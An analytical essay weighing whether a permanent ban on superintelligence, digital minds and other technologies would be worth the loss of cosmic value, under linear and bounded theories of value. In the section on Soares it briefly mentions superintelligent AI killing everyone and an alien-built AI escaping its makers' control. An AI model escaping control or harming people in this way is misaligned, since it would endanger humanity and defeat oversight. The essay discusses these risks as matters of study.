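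The discount matters when people don't know how large the universe is. Suppose one policy would save one life if the universe is small, and another would save 1,000 lives if it is 10^10 times larger. If both sizes are equally likely, someone who counts every life equally should choose the second policy. On Christiano's view, the first policy is better because each life in the larger universe has at most about two ten-billionths of the weight of a life in the smaller one. This violates separability, since learning about distant galaxies can change how much it matters to save someone here.

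### Looking beyond our universe

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai extends the appeal of scale beyond this universe. He suggests that someone who wants to settle other galaxies because there are so many of them has the same reason to seek resources outside this universe. We might be living in a simulation inside a universe with far more resources. Our descendants might be able to escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out from kindness or because they wanted company.

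Escape might not be necessary, because superintelligent beings in another universe could perhaps work out what we would decide and respond to it without simulating us step by step. Dai imagines our descendants using part of this universe's resources to look for such opportunities and decide whether to pursue them.

The potential gains would make 10^22 stars seem small, but we could easily make philosophical mistakes that no experiment would reveal. Dai therefore wants to preserve and improve civilization's ability to do philosophy, including by using advanced AI. Dai isn't sure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an absurdly large reward. But Dai proposes only that we reach a position where we could find out what to do, which is much less reckless than paying the stranger.

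If Dai is right, the resources a ban gives up are a poor measure of the value it loses. A civilization around one star might lose little if it could still do the necessary thinking, while one that settled every galaxy but banned advanced AI might miss the larger opportunity altogether. Forethought suggests that trading with distant civilizations or with our simulators, like searching for infinite value, might bring diminishing returns to resources.

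Christiano is less convinced that larger universes should matter so much more. He thinks people who mainly care about larger universes should probably still try to secure the resources in this one, because our descendants could use them to explore further or trade. A permanent ban on expansion would leave our descendants with much less to trade.

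## How the possibility of vast suffering changes the comparison

Some futures would be worse than extinction, which the comparisons so far have mostly treated as the worst result of developing dangerous technologies. People with access to the whole affectable universe could fill part of it with suffering, far more than a civilization confined to one star could create. How much this favours a ban depends on whether the badness of suffering levels off the way the value of happiness supposedly does.

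### Hells that are ten times larger

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by Forethought's William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a counterpart to common-sense utopia called "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and the only way to prevent it is to build a technology that might painlessly end civilization first. If the technology fails, ten times as many beings will suffer.

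MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that a hell ten times larger is ten times worse. In that case, the technology is worth building only if the painless end is more than 90 percent likely. But making a wonderful society ten times bigger doesn't seem to them to make it anywhere near ten times better.

A view with a floor on value as well as a ceiling gives a very different answer. On the tanh version of bounded total utilitarianism, a hell with −1 unit of wellbeing has a value of −0.76, and one ten times larger has a value of almost exactly −1. A 24 percent chance of the painless end would be enough to justify a 76 percent chance of the larger hell, rather than the smaller hell for certain.

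In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) also argued against a floor. He imagined ten innocent people who suffer great agony for fifty years, and ten million who suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The agony of the ten million seems far worse, but it might not be if extra suffering hardly mattered above some limit. Parfit found such a limit much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

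Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of a floor too, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. But if we compare gambles by expected value, having no floor makes a theory "negatively reckless", meaning that it ranks many years of certain suffering above a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. A theory with a ceiling but no floor will therefore let tiny chances of enormous bads dominate decisions, even though the ceiling stops tiny chances of enormous goods from doing so.

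### One bad star system in 10^22

A bounded view also needs a way to combine goods and bads. Let G be the amount of good in a future, B the amount of bad, and f a curve that levels off.

- Separate aggregation bounds each amount and then subtracts: f(G) − f(B).
- Joint aggregation subtracts first and then bounds the result: f(G − B).

Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. Joint aggregation applies the curve x/(x + 1) to good minus bad, which gives the larger future a value of 0.90 and the smaller one 0.83. Separate aggregation applies the curve to good and bad individually before subtracting, which makes the smaller future better because the larger one's value falls to 0.41.

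The disagreement becomes extreme across 10^22 star systems. Suppose a civilization fills them all and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things. The same share of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be about four millionths of a cent, but for this civilization it is one star system's worth of resources. If one star system's worth of either goods or bads gets halfway to its limit in value, separate aggregation gives this future a value of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

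A one-star civilization that devotes the same fraction of its resources to bad things has practically no suffering, so its value is also 0.5. The table shows the results for other fractions, assuming each fraction is the same in both futures.

| Fraction of resources causing suffering | Value of full future | Value share of one-star civilization | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
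| 10^-24 | 0.99 | 0.505 | 49.5% |
| 10^-23 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 10^-22 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10^-21 | 0.09 | 5.5 | Ban better even with no risk |
| 10^-20 | 0.01 | 51 | Ban better even with no risk |

The case for a ban is even stronger if one happy star system provides more than half of the maximum possible value. Suppose the ceiling is 1, a happy star system is worth 0.8, and a hellish one is worth −0.8. A full future in which one part in 10^22 is hellish is then worth only 0.2, a quarter of the value of a happy civilization around one star.

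But separate aggregation also has a consequence that is hard to accept. On the same curve, a one-star civilization that devoted a quarter of its resources to causing suffering would be worth 0.25, still more than that full future. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt separate aggregation, and therefore the support it gives to a ban.

### Subtracting suffering first

Joint aggregation avoids this result. If one star system in 10^22 is bad, the net amount of good is still almost 10^22, so the full future is worth almost 1. If one star system is worth half the ceiling, the break-even risk stays at 50 percent.

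However, joint aggregation can make enormous amounts of suffering almost irrelevant. If 1 percent of the cosmos were hellish, that would be 10^20 star systems. Turning them all into happy ones would raise the future's value by only about 2 × 10^-24, which wouldn't justify even a one in 10^23 risk of extinction.

Forethought objects that, under joint aggregation, tiny changes can greatly alter the value of the future when goods and bads nearly balance. Suppose half of the 10^22 star systems are happy and the other half are hellish enough to cancel them out exactly. This future has the same value as extinction. If people turned just 50 of the hellish systems into happy ones, its value would jump to 0.99. That would rate the future as nearly perfect, which it is not, because about 5 × 10^21 hellish systems would remain.

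### When survival becomes a bad bet

If badness has no floor, the worst possible future matters far more than the best one. Suppose the ceiling on value is 1, and one star system devoted to suffering is worth about −1. The same suffering across 10^22 star systems is then worth −10^22. If this future has probability q and humanity otherwise gets the best possible future, the expected value of survival is

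**(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10^22**

This is negative if q is greater than about one in 10^22. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that, on such a view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do.

Putting the probability that low would take extraordinary confidence. MacAskill and Assadi expect that a small but non-zero number of future actors might try to maximize the bad. These actors could cause vast suffering without controlling all of space. If different groups divided up space and one used a millionth of it for torture, there would be 10^16 hellish star systems, and the happiness everywhere else could add at most 1 to the total.

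A restrained civilization does better if the ban limits how large a hell can become. Suppose a happy civilization around one star is worth 0.5 and a hell there is worth −1. If nobody can ever leave, the civilization's survival has positive expected value as long as the chance of hell is below one third. But if the ban might fail and allow someone to fill the cosmos with suffering, the chance of that must be below 5 × 10^-23, or an average of one in 10^32 per year over five billion years. Nobody could show that a law or institution was that reliable, so on this view extinction would seem better than the ban too.

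With less extreme numbers, we can add the risk of a terrible future to the break-even formula. Let W be how bad that future is, compared with how good the full future is. If the ban rules it out completely, the formula becomes

**p\* = 1 − s − q(1 + W)**

The table uses Forethought's illustrative figures for the two theories with ceilings. By those figures, the restrained future keeps 80 percent of the value, compared with almost none on the linear view.

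| Theory | W | Break-even extinction risk if q = 0 | If q = 1 in 100,000 | If q = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | nearly 100% | 99.998% | 98% |
| Linear, with suffering counting ten times as much | 10 | nearly 100% | 99.99% | 89% |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Ceiling only | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | Ban better even with no risk |

On the ceiling-only theory, a one-in-50,000 chance of the terrible future is enough to justify a ban even if development carries no risk of extinction. If the chance is above about one in 10,000, extinction is better than development.

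### Replies from defenders of a ceiling

Defenders could put a floor under value, but Forethought points out that near the floor, separate aggregation might require them to approve of adding any amount of suffering to a terrible world to gain a little happiness. Joint aggregation might require them to accept a gamble with equal chances of adding vastly more suffering or just enough happiness to cancel out the existing suffering. They could instead raise the ceiling, so that good futures could outweigh more suffering. But if the ceiling is high enough to help much, one star system no longer comes close to it, which weakens the case for a ban.

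Parfit considered not counting suffering against an outcome when it occurs in additional lives that are worth living overall. The occasional pains of happy people would then not make a populous cosmos worse. But a few people might still have lives that aren't worth living. Parfit imagined a population in which almost everyone lives far better than people do now, but one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. If the value of happiness in each period is limited but the badness of suffering is not, a large enough population of this kind is worse than no population at all.

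Spreading the same lives over time could reverse the verdict. Suppose the value of happiness in any century has a ceiling of 1, which ten billion people are enough to reach, and each miserable life subtracts 0.001. Suppose also that 100 trillion people live, 10,000 of them miserable. If they all live in one century, the total value is 1 − 10 = −9. If ten billion live in each of 10,000 centuries, with one miserable life per century, each century is worth 0.999 and the total is 9,990. This would favour a small, long-lived civilization over a large one, but only because of when people live. Parfit could not believe that timing made such a difference, and he gave up the view that the value of happiness is limited while the badness of suffering is not.

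Another reply is to ignore extremely small probabilities, such as a one in 10^22 chance of hell. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* discusses the objection that unlikely events are sometimes important. Someone who thought the chance of hell was one in a million would need a much higher threshold for ignoring risks, and might then ignore many ordinary dangers.

Forethought notes that aliens might settle our part of the cosmos if we don't, and might be more likely to fill it with suffering. If so, humanity's survival could be good even on a view that puts no floor on how bad outcomes can be. But this is a better argument for expansion than for a ban, since people confined to one star could do little to stop aliens from settling the others.

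Defenders can also deny that a ranking of futures settles what anyone should do, since people can have reasons to preserve humanity other than making the universe as good as possible. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and he expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending it. Defenders who reply this way can accept that extinction would be better without concluding that we should bring it about, but the ranking remains disturbing.

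### Suffering on the linear view

On the linear view, a few bad star systems are a minor flaw. If happiness and suffering count equally, one bad system in 10^22 lowers the value of the full future by about two parts in 10^22. If a tenth of the resources cause suffering in both the restrained and the full future, each loses 20 percent of its value, so the value share stays at 10^-22.

But if expansion would do more harm than good, the linear view favours a ban, mainly because a ban keeps the harm small. The balance could depend on how much weight suffering gets. If a hellish star system is ten times as bad as a happy one is good, the full future is worse than extinction when more than one system in eleven is hellish.

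People may give suffering extra weight because human pain can be so much more intense than human pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that this asymmetry evolved because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within minutes, by being killed, but can't gain nearly as much in the same time. Other kinds of minds might therefore feel joys as intense as our worst pains, which is a reason not to assume that the best futures must be less good than the worst ones are bad.

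Rejecting ceilings doesn't remove every argument for extinction, though. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, starts from two premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy lives we add to a population, we make things worse if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

These premises imply that no number of happy lives can make up for adding even one sufficiently tortured life, provided that any two populations are comparable and that the ranking of populations is transitive and doesn't depend on unaffected people. Total utilitarians avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first premise, but they then have to accept that ten billion people in lifelong agony would be better than some vast number of people whose lives are almost worth living.

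Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on a child's misery, may support Mogensen's conclusion less than it seems to. He thinks readers mainly object to using the child for other people's benefit. When he imagines instead that the child lives far away and that Omelas would have to sacrifice its happiness to rescue her, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness.

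Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and notes that the relevant kind of torture might be so extreme that nobody will ever experience it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that one can reasonably deny that extinction would be bad, especially if people chose not to have children.

If even one tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness, a ban may not help much, since about 5 × 10^18 people would live in common-sense utopia and at least one might suffer that badly. Without the assumption that all populations are comparable, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that some larger number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen suggests that ten billion is a reasonable figure. Common-sense utopia would have fewer tortured lives than that if the rate were below one in 500 million. In a future with 10^22 times as many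 people, the rate would have to be below one in 5 × 10^30.

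## Whether a ban also limits how well resources are used

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a restrained civilization would use each unit of matter and energy as well as an unrestrained one. But the banned technologies might have given people better lives, or let many more people live on the same resources. On the linear view, the value share is then

**s = r × e**

The term e is a restrained civilization's value per unit of resources, divided by the value per unit in the full future. For a civilization around one star, r is about 10^-22, so a low e makes no practical difference on the linear view. A low e matters more when a ban still allows settlement of other stars, and most to people who think a happy society around one star is close to the maximum possible value.

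### What four bans would take away

A ban on self-replicating probes would mainly keep a civilization from using other star systems. Life at home could be just as good, since health and friendships don't depend on machines that copy themselves around distant stars. The civilization might also still reach other stars without such probes. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg said that a laser-pushed sail would be the fastest way to reach another star, but that a generation ship, on which people live and have children during the journey, would be a good way to send people. A ban on every kind of self-replicating machine would be more limiting, because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses such machines to take Mercury apart and collect the Sun's energy. Without them, a civilization might never use much of its own star's energy.

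A ban on digital minds, meaning people who exist as software, would mainly reduce the number of people each star could support. It would also make settlement harder, since missions without a living crew are simpler, as Newberry points out. It wouldn't make biological people's lives worse or stop them from travelling. Digital minds could also make staying home much less of a sacrifice. Sandberg calculated that solar panels over part of the Sahara could run all of humanity indefinitely in uploaded form. He doubts that such a future would last, because somebody would eventually want to see the rest of the universe.

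Radical life extension isn't necessary for settling other stars, so banning it wouldn't confine anyone to the solar system. It would lower the quality of life, but how much depends on whose welfare counts. People alive now could lose most of what they stand to gain from technology. If only total happiness matters, the loss is smaller, because other people are born and use the resources. Suppose people under the ban live for 80 years and are too ill to get anything from the last ten, while people in the full future are almost never ill. Then e is 70/80, or about 0.88.

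That calculation leaves out anything that takes longer than 80 years to achieve or enjoy. Bostrom suggested in *Astronomical Waste* that resources could greatly expand people's mental powers as well as their lifespans, and saw no clear reason why the value of either must fall off sharply. Sandberg thinks people who lived very long lives would have to keep enlarging their memories, since a mind with a finite number of possible states must eventually repeat itself. A ban on altering brains could therefore take away much of the benefit of life extension, even if life extension stayed legal.

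A ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could slow expansion and lower the quality of life. People might still reach other stars, but they would have to do all the science and engineering themselves. They would also have less help deciding how to use their resources. Sandberg thinks engineers can find the best answer to a well-defined problem, such as which material conducts electricity best at a given temperature. Finding the best society is much harder, because minds and societies can vary in many ways.

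We might be unable to recognize some kinds of value. Sandberg notes that consciousness appeared long after life, and concern for justice long after consciousness. If this process continues, the next kind of value could matter more than all the earlier ones together, but perhaps only new kinds of minds could appreciate it. Nobody can put a probability on this, but if it's true, a ban on creating such minds could make e tiny without anyone under the ban noticing.

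### More stars or more minds per star

Estimates of how many people the future could hold show how much a ban on digital minds might reduce that number. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and assumed that an average star could sustain ten billion biological people. Computers powered by a star might instead perform 10^42 operations a second. If running a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, those computers could run 10^25 minds.

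| | Around one star | Around 10^13 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people | 10^10 | 10^23 |
| Digital minds | 10^25 | 10^38 |

By these figures, a digital civilization that never left home would have a hundred times as many people as a biological one that filled the supercluster. Going from ten billion biological people to 10^38 digital minds takes 28 tenfold increases, 13 from having more stars and 15 from switching to digital minds.

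In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that the future could contain at least 10^35 biological human lives, or 10^58 lives if digital minds are included. The biological figure assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet that can support a population of a billion for a billion years. The digital figure comes to about 10^38 lives for each of the roughly 10^20 reachable stars. On these estimates, one star used for digital minds would support a thousand times as many lives as all the reachable stars would if used only for biological people.

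Much of this gap exists because Bostrom's biological estimate assumes a sparse population living on planets. The book adds that rotating space habitats could support perhaps 10^43 biological lives. Moving people into these habitats would then account for eight of the 23 tenfold increases, and digital minds for the other 15. The digital lives supported by a single star would also no longer outnumber all the biological ones.

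Newberry warns against applying the ratio between Bostrom's two totals at every scale, and estimates a much smaller advantage for digital minds. If the biological population grew in proportion to the sunlight available, the solar system could support about 2 × 10^19 people. If digital people needed 20 watts each, as human brains do, one percent of the Sun's output could run about 10^23 of them. That is roughly 10,000 times as many people, and Newberry's figures for Earth give a similar ratio. Newberry's biological total for the Milky Way, 10^25 people, appears to be a slip, since multiplying the solar system's biological population by 10^11 stars gives about 10^30. The lower total makes the digital advantage in the Milky Way a billionfold.

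Digital minds might therefore multiply the population of each star by 10^4 to 10^15. The affectable universe has 10^22 stars, so staying around one star would still reduce a civilization's potential population more than remaining biological would. But on the linear view, a ban on digital minds would be almost as bad as staying around one star. Even if the civilization could settle every star, it would keep at most one part in 10,000 of the value, so the break-even risk would be at least 99.99 percent.

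All this assumes that digital minds would be conscious and have lives as good as ours. If they weren't conscious, a ban would lose nothing, and might stop people from replacing themselves with machines that feel nothing. On the linear view, however, uncertainty about whether they would be conscious isn't enough to justify a ban. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that digital minds are conscious, and that they have no value if they aren't. With the smaller multiplier, an entirely digital future would still have an expected value 100 times that of a biological one, and the break-even risk would be 99 percent.

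### Soares on giving up superintelligence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most direct case against permanently giving up superintelligence in a 2022 essay. He thinks never building it would be a catastrophe. But he wants people to delay it until they know how to make it safe, because he thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into a wasteland.

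In the essay, Soares considers what would happen if people never built advanced AI or greatly enhanced their own intelligence, and no aliens interfered. He gives odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for six outcomes, and close to zero for a seventh, a future about as bad as physics allows.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95 percent of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
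| Weak utopia: worse than that, but at least as good as using all reachable resources to run glorious civilizations of merely human minds | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty good: worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as using them to run lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Less good than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
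| Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |

Soares's forecast for this future is surprisingly hopeful, given that he calls it a huge tragedy. He expects people of present-day intelligence could eventually settle a great many stars, though it would take them much longer. When a society went wrong, some of its members could leave and try living differently elsewhere. They would gradually do much of what a superintelligence would have done for them. But they would lose most of the range of possible minds, and with it a large part of the potential value.

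His optimism depends on people being free to leave. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity would get permanently stuck in a bad state. A ban that kept everyone around one star could lower the quality of life there as well, by removing the main way to escape a failing society. His standard for weak utopia also involves running human civilizations on computers. If a ban also covered digital minds, and the number of good lives mattered, 68 percent would look much too high.

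If nobody interferes, Soares's own odds don't support his guess that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude (at least a hundred times) worse. He gives a 14 percent chance of getting at least 95 percent of the value, and that chance alone is worth about 13 percent of the total in expectation. Unless the small chance of dystopia outweighs it, the loss is at most about eightfold and the break-even risk is at most 87 percent.

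The risk from aliens explains part of the difference. Soares thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually be overpowered, either by aliens (50 percent) or by an AI that aliens had built and lost control of (30 percent). Even if those futures were worth nothing, the remaining 20 percent chance of keeping control would be worth at least 0.026, so the loss would be less than fortyfold. Soares says his numbers are off-the-cuff and probably inconsistent, so it would be unfair to rely on them heavily. But if he is more confident that the loss is at least a hundredfold than he is in these numbers, his estimate of the chance of a strong utopia without superintelligence should be much lower than 14 percent.

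### How much better the best uses of resources could be

Soares's claim is easier to believe if the best uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary ones. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought's MacAskill and Assadi call this "Extremity of the Best". Roughly, the idea is that the other worthwhile things a future civilization is likely to do with its resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best. If this is true, and people need the banned technologies to find or create the best uses, e could be below 0.001.

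Whether a ban also limits how well resources are used depends on how the best uses compare with the ones people would probably choose. Nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't show the likely uses would be much worse than the best ones, because civilizations don't arrange matter at random. Almost no arrangement of metal and rubber is a working car, yet car factories reliably make working cars. Most of the evidence about how the likely uses compare with the best ones comes from human experience.

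Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. If Russell would have traded 40 years for four hours, he valued an hour of ecstasy almost 90,000 times as much as an hour of ordinary life. If Dostoevsky meant five seconds, his ratio was about 60 million. Neither man had to make the trade, and people often exaggerate when describing ecstasy. Still, their reports are some evidence that human experiences vary in value far more than most people's daily lives suggest.

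A preliminary survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite asked people to compare the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense. That would be very unusual if intensity varied the way height does, since the tallest person in a town is never twice as tall as the next tallest. Suppose instead that intensity follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. The chance that the top experience is at least twice as intense as the second is then 2^-α, where α measures how quickly extreme values become rare. If that chance is one half, α is 1, so experiences ten times as intense are only ten times as rare.

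The survey supports a very wide range of intensity if its answers are taken literally. But people may not mean anything exact by "twice as intense", and they may exaggerate the gap between the event they remember best and everything else. Intense experiences also aren't necessarily good.

Research on perception suggests the opposite. Our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling feels like a similar step. Some evidence suggests that pleasure works this way too. If each doubling of a pleasant stimulus added one unit of pleasure, going from 10 units to 10,000 would take 9,990 doublings, far more than the resources of the affectable universe could provide.

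That is a strong argument against getting extreme happiness by giving people more of the same thing, but a much weaker one against getting it from new kinds of experience. MacAskill and Assadi point out that holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding either could be many times better than eating ice cream. The law also describes human nervous systems, and new kinds of minds might not share their limits.

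MacAskill and Assadi also use a gamble. One option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences you've ever had. The other is a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are on balance neither good nor bad. Preferring the first implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as your best so far. They find the first option better, or at least not clearly worse. They have the same reaction when they replace the gamble with three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so this choice tests almost the same ratio without risk.

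These are better tests than asking people to risk death for endless bliss, because nobody in them dies sooner. But it's hard to compare anything with an experience no human has had, and MacAskill and Assadi admit that we may lack imagination. The gamble also starts from the best moments of a person's life. If those are already 100 times as good as an ordinary pleasant day, someone could refuse the gamble and still believe the best possible experience is nearly 100,000 times as good as that day. Whether a restrained civilization loses much therefore depends partly on whether people could live at the level of their best moments without the banned technologies.

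MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about Extremity of the Best, even if pleasure is all that matters. It is even harder to judge under other theories of value. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, for example, they see no obvious way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than ordinary enjoyment of a sunset.

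Agnosticism seems right, but it doesn't imply a moderate value for e. Suppose a ban leaves every star open, and the best uses are equally likely to be twice or a thousand times as good as the uses the ban allows. If we set the value of the allowed uses at 1 in both cases, the full future is worth 501 on average, and the break-even risk on the linear view is 99.8 percent. If we instead set the value of the full future at 1 in both cases, the allowed uses are worth 0.25 on average, and the break-even risk is 75 percent. Choosing which value to hold fixed means setting another exchange rate, and nobody knows how to set it.

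### Reaching the ceiling without the banned technologies

People who believe in a low ceiling on value might think they can ignore all this, because extra good adds little once a society is near the ceiling. That's true only if the society gets near it. On the bounded curve used earlier, a civilization with N star systems that gets a fraction e of the possible good from each has a value share of

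**s = 1 − 2^(−N × e / h)**

The halfway point h is now measured in star systems used as well as possible. When h is 0.3, a catastrophe risk of just over 10 percent can justify a ban for a civilization around one star, but only if that civilization uses its resources as well as an unrestrained one would.

| Value from each unit of resources (e) | Value share, one star system | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
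| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

If a ban still lets a civilization use other stars, the civilization can make up for using resources less well by using more of them. With e at 0.001, it needs 1,000 star systems to reach the 0.90 in the first row. If the ban rules out digital minds and only the number of happy lives matters, the civilization needs between 10,000 star systems and about 2,000 galaxies.

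More stars wouldn't help, though, if value depended on average wellbeing or on kinds of experience that the ban ruled out. Someone who values variety might therefore care more about which minds a civilization can create than about how far it can travel. Suppose again that there are 10^24 kinds of life worth having. The biological people of common-sense utopia would cover so few of them that the break-even risk would be 99.9995 percent. But by Bostrom's estimate, one star could support 10^25 digital minds at once. If each mind was equally likely to be of any kind, they would cover all but about one in 20,000 kinds, and the break-even risk for staying around that star would be only 0.005 percent.

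A restrained civilization might not reach even common-sense utopia. It could perhaps do so with ordinary medicine, good institutions and a lot of time, but no society has come close so far, and superintelligent AI might have helped. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.9 and a world much like today's is worth 0.1. If a restrained civilization had a 60 percent chance of reaching the utopia and otherwise stayed as we are, its expected value would be 0.58. The break-even risk would then be 42 percent, compared with 10 percent if it were certain to reach the utopia, even though the best outcome is worth 0.9 in both cases.
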